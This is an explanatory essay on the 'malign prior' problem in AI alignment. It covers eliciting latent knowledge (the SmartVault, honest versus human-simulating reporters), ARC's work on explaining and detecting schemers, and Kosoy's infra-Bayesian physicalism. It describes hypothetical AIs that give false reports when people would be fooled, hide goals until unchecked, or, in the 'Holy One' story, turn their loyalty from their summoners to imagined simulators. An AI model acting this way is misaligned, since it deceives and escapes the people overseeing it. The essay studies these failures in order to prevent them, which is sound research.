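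This objection is strong against counting goals as if each were equally likely, but weaker against an argument from simplicity, which treats simpler goals as more likely. Mingard and colleagues' result suggests it is more useful to count the settings of a network's weights that produce each behaviour. A simple behaviour can come from far more settings than a complicated one. Bushnaq similarly found that far more programs of a fixed length carry out a short computation than a long one. On this count, a schemer would be likely if schemers took up a larger share of the weight settings than honest models that fit the same data. None of the experiments Hubinger cited compared the two.

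## How does it reappear in work on eliciting latent knowledge?

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, describes a neural network's inductive biases as a kind of prior. Xu notes at the end of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that Christiano had used roughly the same argument to claim that the implicit prior of neural networks is also likely to generalise catastrophically. Christiano proposed that people supply the prior instead. Work on this proposal ran into the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows, which became a research problem of its own.

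### A better prior inside a worse one

In 2020 Christiano pointed out that a program in the universal prior can describe the world directly, or it can describe a reasoner who works out a better prior and uses it to predict the data. He expected the program with the reasoner to get more weight on realistic data, because drawing programs at random isn't a very good prior. Even a reasoner who knew nothing about their surroundings could improve on it, for example by considering only worlds that explain the reasoner's existence and in which the reasoner's choices matter.

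The simulated agents of 2016 gained their advantage in the same way, but this version of the argument requires only a learner whose prior is worse than one it could learn, not another universe. Christiano thought neural networks fit that description, and saw two dangers. The learned reasoner might have an unrelated goal and predict well only until nobody could check its predictions. Or it might have no hidden goal, but its learned standard for a good prediction might not carry over to questions people care about and can't check. Christiano was unsure how serious either danger was in practice. Most of the later work on eliciting latent knowledge concerns the case without a hidden goal.

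### Letting people supply the prior

Christiano called the proposal "learning the prior", and it later became known as imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates it with the task of recognising dog breeds in photos. The method goes like this:

1. Write some notes, Z, on how to tell the breeds apart.
2. Ask people how plausible the notes are, before they see any labelled photos. This gives Prior(Z).
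3. Ask people to assume the notes are true and judge how likely it is that a given photo shows, say, a husky. Train a network f to imitate their answers.
4. Search for the notes that maximise log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the labelled photos x and their labels y.
5. Use f with the best notes to label new photos.

Suppose every husky in the labelled photos is standing in snow. Notes about ears and eyes might fit the labels exactly as well as a note that any dog in snow is a husky, and an ordinary network could learn either rule. If people assign, for illustration, a prior of 2^(−20) to the notes about ears and eyes and 2^(−40) to the note about snow, the notes about ears and eyes score 20 bits higher. The method therefore selects them and should recognise a husky on a beach.

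The network f still has its own strange prior, but this matters less because f only has to imitate people. People can answer for a random sample of the new photos as well as the old ones, so f never has to handle a kind of photo it wasn't trained on. The best notes may be too long for anyone to read, so Christiano suggested that a second model could generate them piece by piece and that AI systems could help people judge them.

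Commenters objected that a model can pass this kind of training and still be dangerous. Suppose people train f on 10,000 answers and then use it for 100,000. A model that gives a disastrous answer at random, once in every 100,000 questions on average, has a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. The reply was that the method makes the answers right only on average, and that rare failures need a separate remedy such as adversarial training. Without the method, though, overseers couldn't tell which answers were bad.

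A later reader, who had come from an article about malign priors, asked how anyone could learn a safe prior using a learner whose own prior might be malign. An agent that could manipulate the learner would also have good reason to manipulate the notes and make them look harmless. The question is fair, because the proposal helps most if networks merely generalise worse than people, and much less if one of them already contains a schemer.

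### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. The SmartVault has a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking video. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

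A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after tampering must in some sense have represented the tampering. So the designers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when people aren't sure.

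Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

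| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases confidently, but the two reporters give the same answers on them, so training on those cases doesn't favor the translator. If someone mistakenly includes the last case and labels it "yes", training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

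Better labels help but don't solve the problem. The designers could ask a person to plan tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows things that an observer would miss. A good enough simulation of human reasoning could still match those labels, but it would fail when the SmartVault used a trick that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor.

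Imitative generalisation was supposed to close that gap by finding the most predictive notes that people could use. But those notes might describe the world without mentioning diamonds, for instance as rules for a physics simulation. People could use them to predict the video and still not know where the diamond was.

According to the report, Christiano started from the worry that gradient descent might produce "a competent consequentialist", and considered using imitative generalisation to learn what the agent knows without learning the agent itself. Translating that knowledge into human terms then emerged as the main obstacle. The problem therefore grew out of a worry about agents, although the report's central example doesn't contain a hostile one.

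### Penalties and their counterexamples

Since the labels don't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would be larger for the human simulator. They reject any penalty that fails in a plausible case, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

A penalty on complexity seems promising at first. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs to locate human concepts in the predictor's model. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translator may have to grow with the predictor. The report works through an example in the Game of Life, with people who see only the number of live cells in each block of 1000 by 1000. They know of an object with 13 cells that moves in a straight line. To answer questions about it, the translator needs the exact pattern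 of cells, while the human simulator needs only the rules that people use. If the pattern had 13 million cells, the rules would hardly change, but the translator might have to be far longer. (This assumes that the pattern has no short description of its own.)

The designers could penalise computation time instead, as a speed prior does. The human simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the world, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. However, if the predictor has 10^13 variables, even a simple question might involve very many of them, while the work of simulating a person doesn't grow with the predictor. Including harder questions in training helps only if the predictor knows the answers and a simulated person would struggle to find them. Questions about encrypted text, for example, could defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues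 found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever set of questions could make honesty the faster strategy.

A third proposal penalises reliance on variables that the predictor computes late, and the predicted video comes last. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips hours later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the end of the video to determine whether a person would notice.

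In the counterexample, a more careful thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it has enough information to conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet enough to conclude whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty favors this shortcut, which gives the wrong answer whenever the thief takes the diamond.

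Comparing answers across many inputs might reveal the human simulator. Suppose that plans containing an innocent-looking step tamper with the camera 49 per cent of the time and really protect the diamond 1 per cent of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about half of cases. People don't know that the step matters and consider tampering and successful protection equally rare, so whenever the diamond appears safe, they think each explanation is equally likely. Across these plans, the human simulator therefore gives a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance of a safe diamond, but almost never reports both together. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers don't have this pattern, so penalising it favours the translator.

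But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would have to identify where people's beliefs are wrong, which might take a model only twice the size of the human model. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, consulting this second model many times could still take less computation than honest translation.

These counterexamples show that a general preference for short or fast reporters doesn't guarantee a translator, but they don't show that training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

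### A wrong answer without a liar

Like the malign programs in the universal prior, the human simulator fits all the data, may be simpler than the hypothesis the user wants, and goes wrong on questions that nobody can check. In both the sealed room and the perfect fake image, the data never include the right answer.

The human simulator has none of the other features of Christiano's agents, such as goals or a strategy. Like a mesa-optimizer, it doesn't need a universe in which to evolve and gets no anthropic update. It gives a false answer when a person would be fooled, whether or not anything important depends on it.

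The SmartVault's search for good actions does pick out those cases. Suppose one plan in a billion would fool people completely. Someone who tried plans at random would almost never find one. But if protecting the diamond is difficult, a search for plans that lead to reassuring videos and answers could well choose one. A planner that the designers built themselves can thus have much the same effect as the agents in the malign prior argument, who sit inside a hypothesis and decide when its predictions will be false.

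This difference affects which remedies could work. Cohen's imitator and Kosoy's algorithm ask a person for help when their models disagree, but a person looking at a perfect fake image would say that the diamond was safe. Removing all agents from the prior wouldn't help either, because the human simulator isn't an agent. As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. No person has to recognise the truth, but at least one reporter has to be honest about the case in question.

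The text of the report mentions neither Solomonoff induction nor a malign prior, although Christiano and Xu had each published a detailed case for the malign prior argument. Beings who simulate our universe appear only in an analogy, where they help by handing over the simulation's source code. The report's argument resembles the malign prior argument, but its case for taking the problem seriously doesn't depend on the universal prior.

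### When the predictor contains an agent

An appendix deals with predictors that do some learning or planning of their own. For example, a predictor might train a small model to simulate certain objects more quickly, and that model may contain knowledge that the reporter can't translate directly. The reporter would have to train a second reporter for the small model, and the result might be another human simulator.

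A predictor could also use an inner model of the world to choose the calculations it predicts will give the lowest loss. This is much closer to the malign prior argument. If such a predictor is sufficiently capable, it can probably distinguish inputs that could have appeared in training from inputs that couldn't, and it might behave quite differently on the latter.

Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalisation to extract the inner model in a form that people can use, without the part that pursues a goal. They would then apply their solution for the simpler case without agents to that model. They also suggest requiring evidence with each answer, such as a demonstration that it came from the fastest reporter that does well in training. They say they have very little idea how hard the problem will be, and don't know whether the simpler case is 50 per cent of the remaining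 difficulty or 5 per cent.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't answer the malign prior argument. It postpones the most similar case, the one with agents, until someone has solved the case without them. That order makes sense if a solution for agents can build on the simpler one, which the paper expects but can't show.

### From reporters to explanations

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most interested in an approach that examines why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is consistent, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. At the time, they couldn't define such a reason precisely or say how to use it in training.

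The Alignment Research Center now describes its research as work on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. Such an explanation starts from the network's own calculations and estimates its output by tracking the statistical properties of the numbers passing through it, without running the network on sample inputs. A researcher who first interned at the center in 2022 wrote in a post it published that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since then.

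*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for making this estimate in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, whose weights are random rather than trained. It credits Neyman and colleagues (2025) with the broader conjecture that some mechanistic method can match or beat any other way of making such estimates. Mechanistic methods could help with rare failures. Sampling takes about a trillion runs to see a one-in-a-trillion failure once, while a mechanistic method might estimate its probability directly. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so the result doesn't show that anyone can explain a trained one, let alone find a hidden goal in it.

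Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he sets out a plan to explain why a model behaves well in training, predict from the explanation how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. An explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

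The case for this work no longer depends on the universal prior. *Returning to ARC* begins with the concern that developers who penalise bad behaviour whenever they see it may end up with models that try harder not to get caught, or with schemers. These dangers would remain even if every version of the argument about simulated universes failed.

Simplicity still plays a part. In a discussion of ARC's plans, a critic argued that deep learning already resembles updating a simplicity prior, and that such a prior doesn't necessarily exclude scheming. The critic couldn't see where ARC would get a "non-malign prior" that would make its search for explanations reliably detect scheming. The search might instead treat "this model always behaves well" as a basic fact about the data, without explaining why it does.

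A researcher who had returned to ARC answered in 2026 that this supposed fact is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts wouldn't accept it. That is plausible, but it assumes that favoring simplicity leads to the intended explanation, and the malign prior argument began as a reason to doubt that favoring simplicity leads to the intended predictor. ARC hasn't tested the idea yet. It first has to explain trained networks in self-contained settings, such as a Python interpreter, where there are no facts about the outside world to account for.

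## Why do infra-Bayesians take it as a reason to change the framework?

Like Wyeth, Kosoy thinks the universal prior goes wrong because it treats a predictor as if it stood outside the world. She has tried to fix this by building infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of ideal agents that avoids this cartesian viewpoint. It rests on infra-Bayesianism, a more general theory that she and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020 for a different purpose.

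### When every hypothesis is wrong

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents non-realizability as the problem the new theory should solve. A problem is non-realizable when the true source of an agent's observations isn't among its hypotheses. A real agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each has to be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, so none of its hypotheses can describe the whole world. In a 2021 interview with AXRP host Daniel Filan, Kosoy said that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world has low computational complexity. She added that it isn't surprising that certainty about something false leads to trouble.

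She gave the example of an endless stream of bits in which the agent can find a pattern in the even-numbered bits but not in the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit, so errors about the odd bits can ruin what the agent learns about the even ones. Suppose that even bits are 0 with probability 0.6, that a third of the odd bits are 1, and that the agent has only two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses, and hypothesis B does the reverse. A's error adds an average of 0.082 bits of log loss per odd bit, and B's adds 0.029 per even bit. After a thousand pairs, B's total loss is about 53 bits lower than A's, and the agent is practically certain that the even bits have no pattern.

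An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe the even bits and leave the odd ones open. In this case, the set contains every distribution in which the even bits are 0 with probability 0.6. It includes distributions in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses, but also ones in which they are all 1 or follow a rule that no computer could work out. The set has to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Economists and decision theorists already used such sets, under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel generalised them and applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions.

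### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions may get a different expected value for the same option under each distribution. It finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and picks the option for which this is highest.

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of the next bit being 1 is between 0.3 and 0.45. Ticket A pays $10 if the bit is 1, ticket B pays $6 if it is 0, and the agent can also buy part of each.

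| Choice | Value if the chance is 0.3 | Value if the chance is 0.45 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $3.00 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| Ticket B | $4.20 | $3.30 | $3.30 |
| 3/8 of A and 5/8 of B | $3.75 | $3.75 | $3.75 |

A Bayesian who settled on the middle of the interval, 0.375, would value all three choices at $3.75 and might pick ticket A, which is worth only $3 if the true chance is 0.3. The infra-Bayesian picks the mixture and, as long as the true distribution is in the set, can expect at least the value it planned for.

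The agent still has a prior, but it is a prior over sets. To value an option, the agent finds the worst case within each set and averages those worst cases, weighted by the prior. If a second, equally likely hypothesis put the chance of a 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, ticket A's worst cases would be $3 and $6, and its value would be $4.50.

Updating is more complicated. An agent that guards against the worst case may plan to accept a loss in one situation to avoid a larger one in another. If it stops considering the other situation once that situation is ruled out, it will abandon the plan. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. One is how likely the present situation was, and the other is what the agent would have received in the situations that didn't occur. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, much as UDT requires.

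Simulated civilisations are among the things an agent can't model exactly. Kosoy thinks this is easy to miss in the usual form of the malign prior argument, because Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing power and can run the simulations in full. That makes the danger look like a peculiarity of Solomonoff induction. A real AI could only reason about such civilisations in outline, so a proper analysis has to allow for hypotheses that leave most of the world unspecified.

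### The Holy One of Bayaria

Kosoy made this point in a review of a post in which Xu had called the prior strange and suggested that a speed prior might help. She answered with a story that doesn't involve Solomonoff induction.

You wake up in a chalk circle with no memories, surrounded by seven wizards. They have summoned you, the Holy One, to save the realm of Bayaria from creatures gnawing through the fabric of the world. The spell has given you great intelligence and a strong desire to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand Bayaria's physics well enough to repair the damage, but you keep wondering why you are the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

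To answer it, you develop "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their inhabitants tend to want. You find that many civilisations would have reason to simulate a world like Bayaria from the Holy One's point of view, so that the Holy One would conclude she was in a simulation. This explains why you are the Holy One. You decide that the simulators are your true summoners, and you set out to do what they want.

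Kosoy draws three conditions from the story: the agent needs a bias towards simple explanations, a cartesian viewpoint, and enough reasoning power to work out who might be simulating it. The simulation hypothesis gets its entire advantage from the bridge rule, because the simulators can write the Holy One's experiences somewhere that takes few bits to describe. It explains Bayaria's physics no better than the ordinary hypothesis does. On AXRP, Kosoy said that the simpler bridge rule might save a hundred bits, which would make the agent consider the simulation 2^100 times more likely.

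Kosoy thinks speed priors and neural networks are at risk too, because any powerful agent needs a bias towards simplicity. A speed prior penalises running a civilisation, but the Holy One can estimate what civilisations are like on average without running one. She also doesn't think it is safe to rely on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection disappears as AI improves. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove the cartesian viewpoint.

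The review is an informal argument, and Kosoy left the formal analysis for later. Its weakest part is the claim about neural networks, which holds only if a trained network needs something like extra bits to locate itself in the world, and nobody has shown that this is true.

### Would a person reason like this?

One commenter on the review thought the Holy One didn't reason like a human, because a person in the chalk circle would probably become attached to the wizard in front of them rather than to the abstract idea of "my summoner". The commenter was confident that no argument about simulators could persuade them to stab a family member.

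Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that the simulators would send the whole family to hell if the commenter refused, and to heaven if the commenter obeyed. Stabbing would then resemble surgery, which also involves cutting people for their own good. The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such theory. Kosoy thought this was only because nobody has a developed metacosmology. A developed one might be more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could.

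The commenter also asked why, if Kosoy could invent a theory that resists the simulators, a clever AI couldn't do the same. Kosoy replied that the argument's strength depends on one's position. The Holy One may find it convincing, but a milkmaid has little reason to think that anyone would simulate a world to deceive her. Matolcsi's farmer made the same objection to the oracle. An AI could therefore be convinced by an argument that its designers would be right to reject.

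Kosoy thought that a cartesian AI might learn to reason without the cartesian viewpoint. One of its hypotheses could be an agent that reasons without that viewpoint and whose goal is to predict the AI's data well. But this agent would have goals of its own, so the AI might escape the simulators' influence but come under that of another unaligned agent.

### Looking for oneself in the universe

The cartesian viewpoint causes trouble even without simulators. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an AI with a towel over its camera, so that every pixel is black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, when a constant of nature changes. This hypothesis takes only slightly more bits to describe than ordinary physics, because "all the pixels are black" is easy to express in terms of the camera's data. Expressing the same condition in terms of particles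 would require a long description of one particular camera. A cartesian agent therefore has to take seriously a hypothesis that physicists would dismiss.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021, describes the world without reference to any agent's data. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and what every program would output. The agent can't run every program, so it is uncertain about their outputs as well as about the physical world. The two are connected, so if a computer runs a program, for example, the number on the screen has to match the program's output.

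The theory uses these connections to work out which programs the universe is running. The universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Otherwise, one can't be sure that it is. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and 0.2 if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3.

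An agent locates itself by applying this test to its own source code. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what the world would be like if its code responded to a red room by lifting the left hand with what it would be like if its code responded by lifting the right. If the two worlds differ, the universe is running the agent's code with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

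The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule. For the warehouse robot, the intended hypothesis no longer has to specify which camera supplies the data or how light on the sensor becomes bits. Simulators can't gain an advantage by making their own data easier to find.

The simulators also can't gain an advantage by running more copies. Kosoy thinks that the number of copies of a program isn't well defined. For example, it's unclear whether a computer that does each calculation twice to catch errors is running one copy or two. A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs its code with a given input, not how many times, so Dai's simulators would lose the 40 bits they gained by running a trillion copies of Predictoria. But Adversaria's universe would still be about as simple as the real one, so the simulation hypothesis wouldn't disappear.

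### What Kosoy and Appel proved

The theorems in the 2021 article cover finite sets of programs and physical states, and a finite number of time steps. They include the bound in the lamp example, which holds for any program with two possible outputs. Kosoy and Appel also proved that their test never contradicts the hypothesis it starts from. Translating an ordinary cartesian problem into the new form leaves each policy's expected loss unchanged, so the theory gives the usual answers in cases people already understand.

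None of these theorems is about simulators. The article argues informally that without bridge rules, malign hypotheses lose their overwhelming advantage, and it accepts that attacks by simulators remain possible. Kosoy told AXRP that the article doesn't explicitly define a simplicity prior for the new hypotheses, although she didn't think defining one would be difficult. Until someone chooses a prior, nobody can count how many bits the malign hypotheses and their competitors each need.

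Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. But two cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, because each agent's hypotheses are about its own data. An AI can therefore see the same evidence as its user and be the only one to conclude that it is in a simulation. If physicalist agents would come to agree, a physicalist AI could come to believe in the simulators only if its user, reasoning equally well, would believe in them too. Kosoy told Christiano that she had neither a proof nor a precise statement of the theorem.

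### Thirty bits

Kosoy and Christiano discussed the physicalist approach in the comments on Wentworth's review of Xu's post. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, but he didn't think it solved the problem, because simulated agents would still have the anthropic update from choosing whom to influence.

Kosoy answered that the advantage might now be small enough for confidence thresholds to work in methods like Cohen's imitator, which asks a person when its leading hypotheses disagree. She had already explained to the commenter on her own review why this wouldn't work with bridge rules. The true hypothesis has so little weight that an AI would have to pause at every small disagreement to avoid ignoring it, and it would then always be pausing.

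Christiano replied that thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. Since 2^30 is about a billion, a threshold can work only if the intended hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than its malign rivals. Even with a 30-bit gap, the system might have to ask about a billion questions, according to the estimate for Kosoy's own algorithm. Christiano didn't think removing bridge rules would shrink the gap to 30 bits.

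Kosoy asked why not. Without bridge rules, a hypothesis contains only the laws of physics, and she couldn't see what a malign hypothesis would explain about those laws that the true one wouldn't.

Christiano didn't answer this question directly. Xu's estimates give Kosoy some support. Xu put simulated agents at least 40 bits behind the intended hypothesis, even with the anthropic update in the agents' favour, before counting any saving on the pointer. But these figures were guesses about cartesian programs, and Christiano believed that a full count strongly favoured the agents.

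Christiano preferred a remedy that starts from what the agent values. The agent would choose actions for their consequences and use induction only to predict those consequences. Malign hypotheses might then dominate its expectations about its own experiences but not its decisions, much as in Matolcsi's weighting by importance. Christiano accepted, as he had in 2016, that the problem returns if the agent has to learn its values from observation.

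Kosoy thought physicalism already worked roughly like this, because a physicalist agent compares whole policies in advance and has no expectations, in the usual sense, about its own experiences. By the end of the exchange, neither was sure what kind of agent the other had in mind, and they had not settled the question about the remaining 30 bits.

### Wanting something not to happen

Physicalism restricts what an agent can want in a strange way, because the agent can be certain that the universe is running a program but can never rule one out. A more detailed description of the world might always reveal further programs. Kosoy's example is that something smaller than quantum fields might turn out to encode large numbers of suffering people.

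Because the agent plans for the worst case, in which a program runs whatever the agent does, it gains nothing by wanting the program not to run. The agent's preferences therefore have to follow the monotonicity principle that running more programs can never make things worse.

If a selfish agent can only experience seeing a red room and seeing a green one, having both experiences must be at least as good for it as having either, and having neither must be the worst outcome. Death is therefore always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and extra copies of itself never do harm. For an unselfish agent, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating a separate world full of misery can't be bad overall. Most people would disagree with both claims.

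Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses in 2021. People may not be perfect physicalists, since their ancestors had no need to be. The formalism may be wrong, or perhaps one should accept the consequences. They also thought that an AI that learned a person's preferences and then forced them to fit the principle would usually do nearly what the person wanted. They expected it to go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and allowing something worse, but by that point something else would probably have gone badly wrong already. A year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

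In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version without the principle, based on mathematics by Kosoy. The original test allows for every set of running programs consistent with the physics, including the possibility that the universe runs all of them. Ogren's version starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more than the physics requires. An agent can then be confident that a program isn't running and sensibly prefer that it doesn't run.

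Kosoy and Appel had considered nearly the same change in 2021. They called it a cheap way out and expected it to make learning harder, because it breaks a useful rule of the original theory. Under that rule, an agent that becomes more certain about the world only rules out possibilities about which programs are running, whereas in Ogren's version greater certainty can add possibilities.

Ogren gives an example with one possible state of the physical world and two possible answers to a calculation. Under the new test, the universe doesn't count as doing the calculation while the agent knows nothing about the answer, but it does once the agent becomes certain of the answer, even though the test had ruled this out before. Nobody knows whether this harms learning, because there is no theory of learning for physicalist agents yet. Ogren considers the lack of such a theory the largest remaining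 gap.

### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Matolcsi, who later wrote about the oracle and the war, spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism on a research fellowship. In February 2023 he published a mostly critical review, in which he questioned the assumption that studying ideal agents will help people understand real AI systems.

Matolcsi explains the case for this assumption with chess. It is very hard to predict Garry Kasparov's moves from the workings of his brain, or those of the chess program AlphaZero from the workings of its neural network. But both play somewhat like minimax, an ideal method that considers every possible continuation. Minimax would never lose to the scholar's mate, a four-move trap for beginners, so one can predict that Kasparov and AlphaZero won't either.

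Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to an ideal agent for this to work. He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Understanding the mathematical difference between a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian agent, he argued, wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements.

Matolcsi was also surprised by how few results the theory had produced, although he noted that only two people had done most of the work. He advised newcomers to try the underlying problems themselves before spending months on the existing mathematics.

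If Matolcsi is right about ideal agents, even a proof that physicalist agents resist simulators would reveal little about a trained network, which nobody designs to be cartesian or physicalist. Kosoy partly anticipated this on AXRP in 2022, when she suggested that some cartesian agents might discover physicalism by themselves. Researchers would then need the theory to understand what those agents believed. This is a reason to study physicalism, but it doesn't show that real systems will come close to it.

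### A smaller motive than non-realizability

The malign prior wasn't the main reason for infra-Bayesianism. The summary that opened the 2020 sequence mentions non-realizability, UDT, and possible applications to reflection and to agents that are part of their world, but not malign priors. The 2021 article on physicalism discusses simulators at the end of a list of problems with cartesian agents. In the 2022 interview, malign priors came up as a topic of their own only when Filan asked Kosoy whether he had forgotten to ask anything. According to Ogren, the main motive for physicalism is that cartesian agents tend to treat their own observations as special, and simulation is one case where this matters.

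More recent introductions follow the same pattern. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (May 2025) starts from non-realizability and the difficulty agents have in modelling themselves. It began a series that ran until December and ended with problems in which something predicts the agent's choices.

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index also lists an April 2025 paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. Ogren's post is the only one listed from 2025 with "physicalism" in its title, and none of that year's titles mentions malign priors. As of May 2026, the index listed no posts from 2026.
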